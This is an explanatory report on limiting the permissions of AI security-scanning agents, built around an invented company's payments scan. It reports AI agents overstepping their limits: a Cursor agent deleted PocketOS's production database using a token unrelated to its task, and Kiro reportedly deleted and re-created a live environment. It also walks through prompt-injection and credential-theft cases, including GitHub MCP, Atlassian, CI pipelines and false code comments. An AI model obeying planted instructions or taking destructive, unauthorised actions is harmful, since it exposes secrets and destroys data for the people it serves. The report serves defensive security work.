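The payments code itself has no such workaround. To have an agent scan this code, the company has to accept that a theft during the scan could expose it, and concentrate on making theft harder and limiting the damage if the code is stolen. For example, the company could remove any passwords from the 3 repositories before the first scan.

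### How permissions combine

Companies usually approve an agent's connections one at a time. Microsoft gives the example of an agent connected to email, files, a ticketing system and a code repository. Each connection may look low-risk, but together they let the agent combine data from several systems and take actions that nobody authorised as a whole. A company that reviews the four connections separately never examines the 11 possible combinations of two or more.

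At the invented company, one administrator might let the agent read tickets so that it can check for duplicates, and another might let it contact the internet so that it can download software for tests. Each decision is reasonable on its own, but together they let a manipulated agent take a password from a ticket and send it to a stranger. Removing either permission prevents this. Removing internet access is easier here, because the company can install the software before the agent starts.

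Permissions also accumulate. Microsoft describes a team that gives an agent a broad "Reader" role because the job seems to involve only reading. The team then wants the agent to fix the issues it finds, which requires write access. Because redesigning the role would take longer, the team grants broader access than it intended. To catch such cases, Microsoft recommends regular access reviews and tools that analyse all of an agent's permissions together.

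The same problem can spread between agents. The agencies warn that if one agent fully trusts another, an attacker who compromises the trusted agent can affect both. A company that reviews each agent's permissions separately could miss this, because neither set looks excessive on its own.

### The confused deputy

An attacker can use an agent's permissions without stealing its credential by making it a *confused deputy*, a trusted program induced to use its own permissions for someone who lacks them. The joint guidance gives the example of an organisation whose agent manages procurement approvals and communicates with suppliers. To reduce friction, the organisation gives the agent broad access to its financial systems, email and contracts, and evaluates those permissions only when first deploying it. Other agents come to rely on its output.

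An attacker then compromises a low-risk tool in the agent's workflow. The attacker sends crafted requests that get the agent to modify contracts and approve payments, which an ordinary user could not do. No alerts go off. The activity looks legitimate in the logs because a trusted agent is using permissions it has, so the attack takes longer to detect.

In the guidance's second scenario, a malicious insider misuses an agent without compromising any tool. The agent installs software updates and has broad write access to the organisation's file systems. The insider asks it to apply a security patch and clean up the firewall logs. It does both, even though the insider is not in the IT group allowed to delete logs. The file system allows the deletion because the agent has permission, and nothing checks whether the insider does.

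Suppose a contractor at the invented company can comment on payments tickets but cannot see the payroll code. The contractor writes a comment asking the agent to compare a payments bug with a payroll file and quote the relevant lines. If the agent reads the comment and has a token for all 400 repositories, the request may well succeed. With a token for only the payments repositories, the code host will block the agent's access to the payroll file, however persuasive the comment is.

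Some systems, including GitLab's Orbit, can limit the agent to what the requester could already see. But a scheduled scan has no requester, so only the agent's own grant limits its access. This makes excess permission in that grant more dangerous.

### A token for 400 repositories and a token for 3

Credential theft is the simplest test of the argument because the thief uses the token to access the code host directly, so the model's behaviour no longer matters.

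| | Token for all 400 repositories | Token for the 3 payments repositories |
|---|---|---|
| The token can only read | The thief can copy all the company's code, including payroll and internal tools | The thief can copy the payments code |
| The token can also write code | The thief can try to plant changes in any service | The thief can try to plant changes in the payments service |
| Clean-up after the theft | Search 400 repositories for exposed passwords and replace them | Search 3 repositories and replace any passwords found there |

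The narrower token covers less than 1% of the repositories, but the possible harm does not fall by 99%, because the payments code may be the most valuable code the company has. The bigger difference is in the thief's access to other systems, since any working password left in the code could open a system that has nothing to do with the scan. Suppose, for illustration, that developers have left such a password in one repository out of every twenty, at random. The wide token would then expose about 20 passwords, while the narrow one would have about a 14% chance of exposing any.

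According to the agencies, attackers can steal an agent's token when organisations leave it unchanged for long periods, share it among several agents or protect it poorly. A shared token also gives each agent more permission than it needs. If the payments agent and a payroll agent use one token, it has to cover both jobs, so a thief who breaks into either agent gets the access of both.

### The CodeRabbit flaw

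CodeRabbit is an AI service that reviews pull requests on GitHub and other code hosts and can report security problems. *How We Exploited CodeRabbit* (Amiet, 2025) describes how researchers at Kudelski Security obtained the service's credentials in January 2025. CodeRabbit ran conventional code checkers alongside its AI model. One was RuboCop, which checks Ruby code and can load extensions named in a configuration file. The researchers put such a file and an extension they had written in a pull request to their own repository. When CodeRabbit's server ran RuboCop, it loaded the extension, which sent the server's environment variables to the researchers. These variables, which are settings a program receives when it starts, included a database password, keys for several AI services and the private key of CodeRabbit's GitHub app.

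With the private key, the researchers could act as CodeRabbit on GitHub. Customers had installed the app more than 80,000 times, and CodeRabbit advertised that it reviewed a million repositories. Amiet uses the million figure for the number of repositories the researchers could have changed, but notes that it probably includes repositories on other code hosts, so the GitHub key alone would have given access to fewer. The app could write code, issues, pull requests and status marks, and it could read private repositories that customers had connected. GitHub's access tokens for the app expired quickly, but anyone with the private key could generate new ones.

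Less access at any of three points would have made the flaw less serious. First, RuboCop needed the files it was checking but none of the server's secrets. Amiet recommends running such tools in isolation, without environment variables, and restricting their outgoing connections. Second, posting a review requires permission to write to pull requests, but not to the code itself. Third, a customer who had connected only one repository would have exposed only that one. The app could not write workflow files, which did limit the damage. An attacker could not have used its tokens to change customers' automated jobs directly, though write access to the code might have made it easier to exploit a job that already had a flaw.

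While CodeRabbit's server was running the researchers' code, the company's AI reviewer commented on the pull request. It correctly warned of a critical security risk, but the warning had no effect on what the server did.

The researchers tried the key on only a few installations, to avoid disrupting the service. CodeRabbit's *Our response to the January 2025 Kudelski Security vulnerability disclosure* (2025) explains that RuboCop was the only service running outside the sandbox, contrary to the company's own standards. The company replaced the exposed credentials within three hours and found no evidence that anyone had accessed customer data, so the case shows only what an attacker could have done.

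Kudelski Security found a similar weakness in another AI review tool, Qodo Merge. *How We Exploited Qodo* (Amiet, 2026) reports that the researchers obtained a key with administrator permissions for the vendor's AWS account. They also ran code on the server behind its GitHub app, which could have given an attacker write access to customers' repositories.

### The Salesloft Drift thefts

In August 2025, attackers took data from companies that had connected Drift, Salesloft's AI chat agent for sales, to their systems. The attackers used stolen OAuth tokens, which let one service act inside another without the user's password. Drift doesn't scan code, but it had the same kind of standing connection to its customers' systems that many scanning products have.

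According to ITPro's *Salesloft Drift hackers had access to company GitHub account for months*, the attackers had access to Salesloft's GitHub account between March and June. They downloaded content from several repositories, added a guest user and set up workflows. They later got into Drift's AWS environment, took the tokens for customers' integrations and used them to access customers' data. When The Hacker News (2025) reported these findings in September, it was not yet known how the attackers had entered the GitHub account.

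*Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports that the attackers used the tokens between 8 and 18 August to export large volumes of data from Salesforce, which companies use to store customer records, including support cases and user details. They then searched the data for AWS keys, passwords and access tokens for Snowflake, a data storage service. Larsen and colleagues at Google believe the attackers' main purpose was to collect such credentials. Help Net Security's *Salesloft Drift data breach* reports that some of the affected companies found their customers' secrets in support tickets.

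Larsen told CyberScoop that Google knew of more than 700 organisations that the thefts might have affected. The Hacker News reported in September that 22 companies had confirmed an impact. Neither figure is a reliable total, because the first counts potential victims and the second omits any that had not spoken publicly.

The same attackers also used tokens for Drift's email integration, but gained much less from them. On 9 August they accessed email in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. Larsen and colleagues explain that the attackers could reach only those accounts at a company that were specifically configured to work with Drift. Both sets of tokens came from the same vendor, so how much a customer could lose depended largely on how much it had connected to Drift.

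The Salesforce thefts show the risk of letting a scanning agent read every ticket, which a security team may regard as harmless because reading changes nothing. People paste error logs, settings and sometimes passwords into tickets, and a thief can search years of them in a few minutes. If the invented company's agent can read only the payments project, or only a short list of possible duplicates, a thief who steals its credentials can get fewer of those passwords.

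### The Trivy compromise

Trivy is a widely used open-source scanner that looks for known vulnerabilities with conventional methods. In March 2026, attackers turned it into a tool for stealing credentials from the organisations that ran it.

Aqua Security maintains Trivy, and its *Ongoing Investigation and Continued Remediation* (2026) traces the attack to late February. The attackers exploited a misconfiguration in the project's automated jobs on GitHub and extracted a privileged access token. The Trivy team disclosed the incident on 1 March and replaced its credentials, but it missed some. Microsoft (2026) also attributes the later attack to access left over from the first incident.

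On 19 March, the attackers used the access they still had to publish a malicious version of Trivy. They also altered 76 of the 77 version labels on the component that runs Trivy inside GitHub jobs. Many organisations' jobs refer to the component by one of these labels, so those jobs began running the attackers' code although nobody had changed them. The malicious code ran before the scan and collected whatever secrets it could find on the machine. The genuine scan then ran, so users saw the results they expected. The Trivy team contained the attack after about three hours, but the attackers got back in and published more malicious software on 22 March.

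Aqua Security told users to treat every secret that the affected machines could access as exposed. An organisation's losses therefore depended on which secrets the machine running the scanner could access, whether or not the scan used them. Good judgment by the scanner would not have helped, because the attackers had replaced part of the scanner. An AI agent's good judgment would not help either if someone replaced part of its harness.

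CERT-EU, the cybersecurity service for EU institutions, concluded with high confidence that attackers had used the Trivy compromise to steal an AWS key from the European Commission on 19 March. The key gave them management rights over other Commission AWS accounts. They used it to create another key, attached to an existing user, to try to avoid detection. The first alerts came on 24 March, and the Commission secured the stolen key the next day. By then, the attackers had copied about 91.7 gigabytes of compressed data from the account behind the "europa.eu" websites. The data related to sites hosted for up to 71 clients, 42 of them within the Commission, and included names, email addresses and some email content. Another criminal group published the data on 28 March.

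All the known losses came from one account, and CERT-EU has found no sign that the attackers moved into the others. But the excess permission could have made the damage much larger. A vulnerability scanner does not need management rights over several cloud accounts, whatever else the Commission used the key for. CERT-EU recommends checking whether automated build and test jobs can access AWS credentials, and limiting any credentials they need to the minimum permissions.

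Separation protected Aqua Security's commercial products. The company builds them outside GitHub, and they share no repositories, automated jobs or secrets with the open-source project. It found no indication that the attack affected them. The invented company could likewise run its weekly scan on a machine that holds no cloud keys and no credentials for other jobs. Attackers who compromised the scanner could still take the payments code and that week's findings, but they wouldn't find a key to the production account there.

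## Instructions hidden in code, issues and tickets

An attacker may be able to turn an agent into a confused deputy just by writing a few sentences that the agent will read and treat as instructions. This is called prompt injection, or *indirect* prompt injection when the text arrives in a file, ticket or web page rather than from the user.

### Why a model cannot reliably separate data from instructions

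A language model works on a single sequence of text. When the payments agent opens a file, the harness adds the file's contents to the sequence that already holds the company's instructions, and the model produces its next step from the whole sequence. Nakibly and Babo (2026) point out in *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* that the model has no reliable way to tell the company's instructions from the file's contents. A harness can put markers around the file and instruct the model to treat everything between them as data, but the markers and that instruction are also text in the same sequence, and nothing forces the model to respect them.

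Computer processors handle a similar problem more firmly, because they can mark part of memory as data and refuse to run anything stored there as code. Christodorescu and colleagues contrast this with a model that makes security decisions. Even if the model correctly denies access 99% of the time, attackers can look for the other 1%, and nobody can prove that the model will always decide correctly.

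Training a model to ignore every instruction it reads would not work either, because agents need some of those instructions. Christodorescu and colleagues give the example of a tool's documentation, which comes from outside and is supposed to change what the agent does. The payments agent may also have to follow the build instructions in a repository before it can test anything. Whether an instruction is legitimate depends on who wrote it and how far it changes the task, and agents usually have little information about who wrote the instructions they read.

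### How a security review exposes an agent

Many agents could avoid text from strangers, but a scanning agent has to read code that may be hostile. Anyone with a GitHub account can open an issue on a public repository, and the maintainers' agents may then read it. Those agents usually receive the raw text, including comments that GitHub doesn't display. In July 2026, someone filed an ordinary-looking bug report with Google's Gemini CLI project. Nakibly and Babo found a hidden comment in it with instructions for the agent that checks for duplicate issues to expose the project's access token.

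The invented company's repositories are private, so strangers cannot open issues there. But the payments service probably includes open-source libraries written by strangers, and staff may paste customers' complaints into tickets.

The AI Now Institute's *Exploit Brief* shows how an attacker could use a library against the agent that reviews it. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic and OpenAI Security Tools Could Fuel Cyber-Attacks, Researchers Warn*, Heidy Khlaaf and Boyan Milanov published the research on 8 July 2026. They added files to a copy of an open-source library so that a harmful program appeared to be part of the library's security checks. Then they asked Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex to test the library's security. Both agents ran the program on their host machine without asking the user.

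The attack worked with Claude Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. Both products were in a mode where an AI classifier approves commands it rates as safe. In some runs, Sonnet 5 identified that the added files were not part of the original library, but the agent still ran the program. Running a project's own checks is a reasonable part of a security review, which may be why the request didn't stand out. Khlaaf and Milanov repeated the attack many times but do not report a success rate. They informed both vendors, although the attack falls outside the vendors' disclosure policies.

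The AI Now Institute recommends that organisations with safety-critical operations not let any agent read untrusted data if it can also run arbitrary code or reach security-critical systems. Applied strictly, this would rule out most of the testing that makes scanning agents useful. The institute also doubts that sandboxes are enough, because attackers can exploit flaws in them, but its own demonstration did not include an attempt to escape one. A harmful program could still steal much less from a sandbox on a machine that holds no other secrets than from a developer's laptop.

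The agent's tools are another source of instructions. The security company OX Security analysed 542,207 open-source components between July and October 2026, including servers for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting AI models to other software. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find a New AI Attack Path* reports that 22% of the MCP servers OX Security flagged as suspicious contained prompt injection or tool poisoning. The figure covers only suspicious servers, so it does not show how common the problem is among all MCP servers.

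### The three conditions for data theft

In *GitHub MCP Exploited*, Willison names three conditions that together let an attacker steal data through an agent: the agent has access to private data, it reads malicious instructions, and it can send information out. He calls this combination the "lethal trifecta". A manipulated agent that cannot send information out may still collect the private data but cannot deliver it to the attacker.

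Claude Code Security Review, one of Anthropic's vulnerability scanners, met all three conditions. It checks pull requests, which outsiders can write. A researcher named Guan put instructions in the title of a pull request. The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties, then kept quiet* reports that the agent followed them and included credentials in its output, which the workflow then posted as a comment on the pull request. The exposed secrets could include an Anthropic key and GitHub access tokens.

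The table applies the conditions to the invented company's scan, assuming the agent has only the minimum rights for each step.

| Step | Text an outsider may have written | Private data | Way to send data out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the code | Open-source libraries, contributed code | The payments code | None |
| Trace it into other repositories | The same, in more repositories | More of the company's code | None |
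| Test a suspected flaw | Files and output of the program under test | The code in the sandbox | None without outside network access |
| Check for duplicates | Customers' complaints in tickets | Known flaws, some unfixed | None with read access only |
| File a ticket | Passages the agent copied from its reading | The new finding | The ticket, if outsiders can open it |
| Propose a fix | Passages the agent copied from its reading | The code around the flaw | The patch, if it goes to a public repository |
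| Judge exposure in production | Documents that quote outsiders | How the live service is set up | None with an exported copy |

A single step meets all three conditions only if outsiders can see the ticket or the patch, but the conditions can also be met across several steps. If one agent does the whole scan, an instruction hidden in a library may stay in its context while it reads tickets and writes its report. If any step lets the agent send data outside, it can then expose what it read earlier. Dividing the work among several agents helps only if the notes they pass on don't include the instruction.

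The company cannot scan its code without giving the agent private data, and it can rarely rule out untrusted text. The third condition, a way to send data out, is usually the easiest to remove. Blocking internet access is not enough, because data can also leave through a ticket, a public comment or a pull request.

### The GitHub and Atlassian connectors

In May 2025, the security company Invariant Labs demonstrated an attack on agents that use GitHub's official MCP server. The researchers put malicious instructions in an issue on a user's public repository. When the user asked the agent to look at the open issues, it copied information from the user's private repositories into a public pull request. The agent could read those repositories because it worked through the user's own account, as heise online's *Attack via GitHub MCP server* notes. According to Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited*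 (2025), the leaked information included the names of private projects, the user's plans to move abroad and their salary.

The agent ran on Claude 4 Opus, then a very recent model. DevClass' *Researchers warn of prompt injection vulnerability in GitHub MCP* reports that Claude Desktop asks users to confirm each action by default, but that the researchers suspected many users choose "always allow". Invariant Labs did not record a response from GitHub. It argued that GitHub could not solve the problem alone because the server code had no flaw.

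Invariant Labs recommended giving agents access only to the repositories they need. It also proposed limiting an agent to one repository per session, a rule its own product can enforce. The agent would have had no private repositories to leak if it had been able to access only the public one. The one-repository rule is harder to apply to the payments scan, which has to follow code between repositories. A company could instead start a separate agent for each repository, or prevent any session that has read private code from writing to a public place.

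A month later, Cato Networks demonstrated a similar attack on Atlassian's MCP server. Waizel, Attiya and Bamberger (2025), in *Cato CTRL Threat Research*, describe an outsider who submits a support ticket containing malicious instructions. When a support engineer uses an AI tool to process the ticket, the tool carries out the instructions with the engineer's permissions. It reads internal data that the outsider should never see and writes the data into the ticket, where the outsider can read it. The outsider needs no access to Atlassian's server.

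This was a proof of concept. Neither Cato's report nor Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Warn of 'Living off AI' Attacks* includes a response from Atlassian. Cato recommended a rule that blocks or raises an alert on any attempt by the AI tool to create, add or edit something. Blocking those actions would have prevented the agent from writing the stolen data into the ticket, while an alert might have come too late.

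In a similar attack, Marina Simakov of Zenity Labs used a Jira ticket to compromise the coding agent Cursor (Snyk, 2025). In July 2026, *Azure DevOps Prompt Injection Targets AI Coding Agents* (Underhill, 2026) reported that hidden instructions in Microsoft's development platform could lead agents to sensitive data through a developer's permissions. These attacks are a reason for the invented company to give the scanning agent its own identity. If the agent used Ana's account, an attacker could use a malicious ticket to reach everything Ana can read.

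### Coding agents in build pipelines

Elad Meged of Novee Security demonstrated attacks on agents that run automatically in build pipelines, the jobs that test and package software. He tested Claude Code, Gemini CLI and Codex with default settings on their vendors' own repositories, and presented the full results at the Black Hat security conference in August 2026. Underhill (2026) reports in *Black Hat 2026* that the attacks could start from a single malicious GitHub issue.

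In Anthropic's pipeline, Meged could run his own commands, read arbitrary files and steal credentials for GitHub and Anthropic's service. Witts (2026), in *Researcher Finds Same Trust Flaw Across Claude Code, Gemini CLI, And Codex*, counts three successive vulnerabilities, each of which Meged found after Anthropic had patched the previous one. Even after Anthropic removed the agent's ability to run shell commands, Meged obtained secrets with commands that the harness approved automatically because they only read data. Anthropic paid bounties for the findings and assigned the case an entry in the CVE catalogue.

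Google's agent was using the settings the company recommended for untrusted input, but its harness failed to enforce one of the restrictions when a command ran. The attack exposed credentials and could have let an attacker tamper with software that other people install. Google gave the flaw the maximum severity score of 10.0 and redesigned how the agent decides what to trust, which broke compatibility with some existing setups.

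Two stages of an OpenAI workflow shared files. An attacker could plant instructions during the first stage that the second stage, which had more permissions, treated as trusted. OpenAI split the workflow into isolated jobs and documented the instruction file as untrusted input. Witts reports that the vendors have patched all the vulnerabilities, but Underhill warns that organisations with similar workflows may still be at risk.

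Meged told Help Net Security that prompt injection was "just the delivery mechanism". In its article *An AI agent can pass every safety check and still leak secrets*, he attributes the vulnerabilities to how harnesses pass trust from one stage to the next. A harness may approve a command because it only reads a file, then publish the output because publishing is the default. Each decision looks safe, but together they leak the file. In his last round of tests on Claude Code, Meged got secrets out without a connection to his own server. According to Witts, Meged used public download counters on Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models.

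This makes the third condition harder to rule out than it appears in the table. If an agent can contact even one approved website, an attacker may be able to signal through it. Meged advises security teams to trace everything the agent produces to the next program or person that uses it. For the payments scan, that means checking who can open the tickets and whether an agent with write access acts on the scanning agent's notes.

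### How often injections succeed

The largest of the recent tests was a public competition in which 464 participants made 272,000 attempts to manipulate 13 models. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports the results for agents that call tools, write code or operate a computer. Participants had to make an agent do something harmful without the user noticing. They succeeded 8,648 times, in about 3% of attempts. Success rates ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Anthropic and Google have since released newer models.

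Even at a success rate of 0.5%, an attacker who keeps trying may succeed. If each attempt had an independent 0.5% chance, 200 attempts would give about a 63% chance of at least one success. Real attempts are not independent, since a model that resists one version of a trick will often resist the next. But attackers learn from failures, and some strategies in the competition worked across several families of models.

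Attempts in ordinary public projects are rarer and weaker. Nakibly and Babo searched about 142.7 million GitHub issues, pull requests and comments for hidden text addressed to AI agents. The search covered every public issue and pull request from June to September 2026, plus about a year of archived activity. Two AI models filtered the hidden text, and the researchers reviewed the remaining items by hand. They found 43 attacks, about one in 3.3 million items. More than half targeted the maintainers' own agents. One in five named the agent's real tools or output fields, so those attackers had evidently studied the project first.

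The researchers then replayed the 43 attacks against five models. The attacks succeeded against one small, fast model in 19% of cases. Once the researchers removed the hidden comments, the attacks succeeded against none of the models. A harness could easily remove hidden comments from tickets before the model sees them. The census counted only text that people cannot see on GitHub, so it would have missed the AI Now Institute's attack, which used misleading documentation in plain view. Removing hidden comments would not have stopped that attack either.

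Attackers succeed much more often when they put instructions where an agent looks for them. Coding agents look for files such as AGENTS.md, in which developers leave standing instructions for a project. Help Net Security's *AI coding agents fall for malicious instructions planted in the Downloads folder* (2026) reports that the security company Forever Security found a malicious file of this kind on a customer's computer and tested it. Codex followed the file in more than 90% of attempts. Claude Code followed a different file, which the researchers wrote for it, about half the time. Forever Security sells protection against such attacks, and the tests used specially prepared files.

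These percentages measure different things, so they cannot be averaged into a general risk. The competition included many failed experiments, while Forever Security tested files that the researchers already knew could work. Given these results, the invented company should keep the scan's instructions outside the repositories and configure the harness not to load instruction files from the code under review.

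### Corrupted findings

Narrow permissions still limit what a manipulated agent can fetch or send, because systems outside the model enforce them. But the agent needs permission to report its findings, and it can use that same permission to report something false.

Suppose someone adds a comment to the refund page, claiming that another system has already checked who owns the order. If the agent believes the comment, it may dismiss a real vulnerability and report that the page is safe. An attacker could also get the agent to invent serious flaws to waste developers' time, or to propose a "fix" that removes a useful check.

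False comments can make AI vulnerability detectors judge flawed code to be safe. *ALIBI* (Wu and Nita-Rotaru, 2026) tested this on four detectors. One model wrote working C or C++ code containing a null-pointer dereference, a flaw in which a program tries to use a memory address that may be empty. It then added comments claiming the code was safe and revised them in response to the detector's explanations. Across 125 flaws, with the code unchanged, the comments changed the verdict from vulnerable to safe more than 90% of the time on every detector, and every time on one. The most effective comments steered the detector's reasoning or cited made-up results from other security tools.

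The experiment favoured the attacker, who could query the detector repeatedly and read its reasoning. An outsider could not do that with the invented company's private scanner, though they could practise on a copy if the company used a commercial product. The detectors also used GPT-4o or smaller models, which are far behind current ones, so the 90% figure may not apply to a modern scanning agent. However, no comparable result shows that current models have solved the problem.

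Telling a detector to distrust comments gave only limited protection. Two design changes worked substantially better. In one, a separate run analysed the code with all comments removed, and the detector started from that analysis. In the other, a second model removed comments it could not verify from the code. Wu and Nita-Rotaru advise against deleting every comment, because earlier research found that comments help detectors. On the refund page, a true comment about an ownership check elsewhere could prevent a false alarm.

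### Independent verification

Companies can have a person or another system check the agent's conclusions. Cynative, an open-source security research agent, combines such checks with read-only access. Help Net Security's *Cynative* explains that the tool blocks changes to cloud accounts by default, so a successful injection should not be able to alter them. Cynative's co-founder, Shaked Zin, acknowledges that this does not protect against "a poisoned chain of reasoning". A separate verifier therefore reads the original evidence and makes two independent attempts to disprove each finding. If anything looks abnormal, the finding stays unverified. The article gives no measurements of how well this works.

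To be independent, the verifier has to use different evidence from the agent it checks. One of the detectors in Wu and Nita-Rotaru's experiment used several agents that debated each possible flaw before a review board gave a verdict, yet the false comments still succeeded more than 90% of the time. If every reviewer reads the same misleading comment, adding reviewers may not help much. One alternative is to remove the comments before the verifier reads the code. Testing a running copy of the service is better still, because comments cannot change what the program does.

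Verification is much better at catching invented findings than suppressed ones. Mandiant's consultants try to exploit each flaw that their agents confirm, so an invented flaw should fail at that point. But if a manipulated agent never reports the refund page, a consultant who checks only the confirmed findings has no reason to look at it. The same applies to Cynative's verifier. To find suppressed flaws, a company has to recheck code in which the agent reported no flaws.

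The invented company could do this by running a conventional static scanner alongside the agent, since such tools could still detect the flaws in Wu and Nita-Rotaru's experiment. A static scanner would probably miss the flaw in the refund page, so the company could also automate the test with two customers and run it every week, whether or not the agent classified the page as safe.

The harness could also require the agent to record why it dismissed each suspected flaw. If the reason depends on a claim in a comment, a person or another program can check the claim at its source. For the refund page, an engineer would look at the system that supposedly checks who owns the order. This would still miss flaws the agent never recorded, so the company should occasionally have a person review part of the payments code without seeing the agent's conclusions.

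## Misconfigured access and agents that exceed their task

An agent can do serious damage with no attacker involved. One cause is *misconfigured access*, where people grant more than they intended. At the invented company, an administrator might click "all repositories" when they meant to select only the 3 payments repositories. An agent can also *exceed its task* by using a valid permission for something nobody asked for. For example, the company might deliberately let the agent reset the test database in staging, and the agent might wipe it when a login test keeps failing, even though Ana's team is using it.

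A company can find misconfigured access before anything goes wrong by comparing each grant with a written record of the access it intended to give. It can't use that comparison to predict what an agent will do with permissions the agent is supposed to have. Many incidents involve both misconfigured access and an agent that exceeds its task, and the companies concerned then argue about which one to blame.

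### How permissions grow

Security teams call it *role creep* when a role gradually widens until it covers far more than anyone would have approved at the start. In Microsoft's example, which is typical, a team later widens a "Reader" role to allow fixes. Each decision has a sensible reason, but the agent ends up able to change everything it can read without anyone having decided that it should.

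Access-denied errors can also lead to role creep. AWS's *AGENTSEC03-BP03 Implement least privilege with dynamic boundaries* warns against widening an agent's permissions whenever it is refused access, without first checking whether it has a legitimate need. In the payments scan, a trace might stop because the agent cannot open the shared login library in a fourth repository. An engineer in a hurry could grant access to all 400 repositories, see the scan finish, and never reverse the change, even though the trace needed only one more repository. If the agent was refused access while doing something outside its task, it did not need any additional access.

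*Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) cites some evidence that excess permissions are normal. In a 2023 Microsoft report, identities used only 1% of the cloud permissions they held, and Koishybayev and colleagues (2022) found that 99.8% of 447,000 automated GitHub workflows had more permissions than they needed. Both figures are several years old and mostly describe people and ordinary programs. Agents are likely to make the problem worse, because they can attempt many more kinds of action, which gives engineers more reasons to expand their permissions.

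AWS recommends removing unused permissions every quarter. On that schedule, an unnecessary permission could stay in place for 13 weekly scans. AWS also recommends a permission boundary, a limit that still applies if someone later widens the role. The invented company could set a boundary that excludes the production account. If an engineer then gave the scanning role broad cloud access by mistake, the agent would not gain access to production.

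Microsoft advises companies to require new approval whenever an agent's workflow changes materially, and to use separate roles for reading and fixing. Under that advice, the team in the "Reader" example would have needed to create a second role for the fixes, and someone would at least have had to write down what the fixes required. Microsoft also warns that temporary access with no expiry becomes permanent in practice.

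### Permission checks that go out of date

Access that is appropriate when a scan starts can become inappropriate within an hour. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies describe an agent that sorts customer support tickets and looks up account information. The organisation adds another company's scheduling component without properly reviewing its privileges, and gives it broad access at start-up. After an attacker compromises the component, the agent keeps relying on the authorization decisions it stored at the start, so it can use sensitive account functions that should require a new check for each request. The attacker then moves on to neighbouring agents that handle billing and refunds.

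Although the attacker causes the harm in this scenario, the stale permission already existed and could do damage without an attacker. Suppose Ana withdraws the agent's access to one payments repository an hour into the scan because a colleague has accidentally saved customer records there. If the harness checked permissions only at the start, the agent could keep reading the repository for three more hours.

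A code host that checks every request would refuse the agent as soon as Ana withdrew its access. But if the harness copies all 3 repositories to its own machine when the scan begins, the agent makes no further requests to the host, and withdrawing access doesn't affect the copy. The harness would also have to delete its copy when the company changes the grant.

Lists of approved systems go out of date. An address may belong to a test server when an engineer adds it to the list, and to a live server a year later. The agent would then be working on the wrong system while following its permissions.

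### The Kiro outage

In mid-December 2025, AWS Cost Explorer, which customers use to track their cloud spending, stopped working for about 13 hours in one region of mainland China. The Financial Times later linked the outage to Kiro, Amazon's AI coding agent. According to TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools*, the newspaper relied on four unnamed people familiar with the matter. One said that engineers had let the agent resolve an issue without intervention, and that the outages were "small but entirely foreseeable". According to CRN's *AWS Outage Was ‘Not AI’ Caused Via Kiro Coding Tool, Amazon Confirms*, the newspaper's central claim was that Kiro chose to "delete and re-create the environment".

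Amazon blames user error, "specifically misconfigured access controls", and says the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or a manual action. It says the event was extremely limited, affecting one service in one of its 39 regions, and that no customer contacted it about the interruption. It calls the newspaper's claim that a second event affected AWS "entirely false". CRN reports that Amazon considers the involvement of AI tools a coincidence.

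Amazon's statement confirms the outage and the misconfigured role but does not describe what Kiro did. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1442* still treats the deletion as an allegation. Geo News' *Behind Amazon's service outages* reports that the engineer involved had permission to deploy changes without further approval, which would explain how one decision by an agent could affect a live service.

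If the reports are accurate, both failures contributed. Amazon is right that a person with the same role could have deleted the environment, but that only explains why the deletion was possible, not why an agent fixing a problem would choose something so drastic. An engineer might have made the same choice, but would probably have known that customers were using the service.

Amazon has since introduced mandatory peer review for production access. This makes sense under either account, because it puts a second person between an engineer's tools and the live service. It also suggests that Amazon did not think correcting one role was enough.

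### The PocketOS deletion

The PocketOS incident is better documented, because PocketOS and its hosting company both published detailed accounts. PocketOS makes software that car rental businesses use to manage bookings and vehicles. On 24 April 2026, its coding agent, Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the production database with a single request that took nine seconds.

PocketOS's founder describes an AI agent that was doing a routine task in staging when it found that a credential did not match (Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, saved on Readwise). The agent decided to fix this by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's systems. It searched for a token to do so and found one in a file unrelated to the task. Someone at PocketOS had created that token to add and remove web domains, but it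 also allowed the holder to delete volumes, including this one, which held live data.

The next morning, customers arrived at rental offices that had no record of their bookings. Crane restored a three-month-old backup and helped the businesses rebuild the missing bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. Railway later recovered the data, which Crane confirmed in a message dated 27 April (Tom's Hardware, 2026).

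Crane blames both vendors, arguing that Cursor's advertised protections against destructive actions did not work and that Railway let a program delete a production volume without confirmation. Abdelwahab replies for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that its interface carried out an authenticated request as it always had. Railway's dashboard already gave users 48 hours to undo a deletion, but the older interface that the agent used did not. Railway has since added the same delay there, which reduces the damage that any token with permission to delete data can do.

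The two accounts conflict over whether Railway's tokens could be restricted. Crane says they could not be limited by operation, environment or resource. Abdelwahab lists narrower tokens that cover one workspace, one project or one environment, and says PocketOS's token covered the whole account. He concedes that Railway's interface did not make the choice clear and that the easiest option gave the token more access than the work required.

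Crane therefore seems to be wrong about environments, but he has a point about operations. Abdelwahab mentions detailed permissions only for the type of token that lets outside apps act on a user's behalf. If the web domains belonged to the live service, a token limited to the live environment might still have been able to delete its database. PocketOS needed a token that worked only in the right environment and could only manage domains.

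PocketOS had granted more access than it intended, since Crane says he would never have stored the token if he had known what it could do. The agent also exceeded its task, because nobody had asked it to delete anything or to use a token meant for another job. Preventing either failure would have saved the database. But a review of the permissions PocketOS had deliberately given the agent could easily have missed the danger, because the token was stored in a file. The invented company should therefore review the agent's permissions and also search the scanning machine for stray credentials.

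Crane published the agent's written explanation, in which the agent listed the safety rules it had broken and said it had guessed that the deletion would affect only staging. This is weak evidence of why the agent acted, because a model writes such an explanation afterwards and can make it plausible whether or not it is true. The incident does show that the rules in the agent's instructions failed to stop it. Crane concludes that such rules are only advice, and that enforcement has to come from the token and the system that receives the request.

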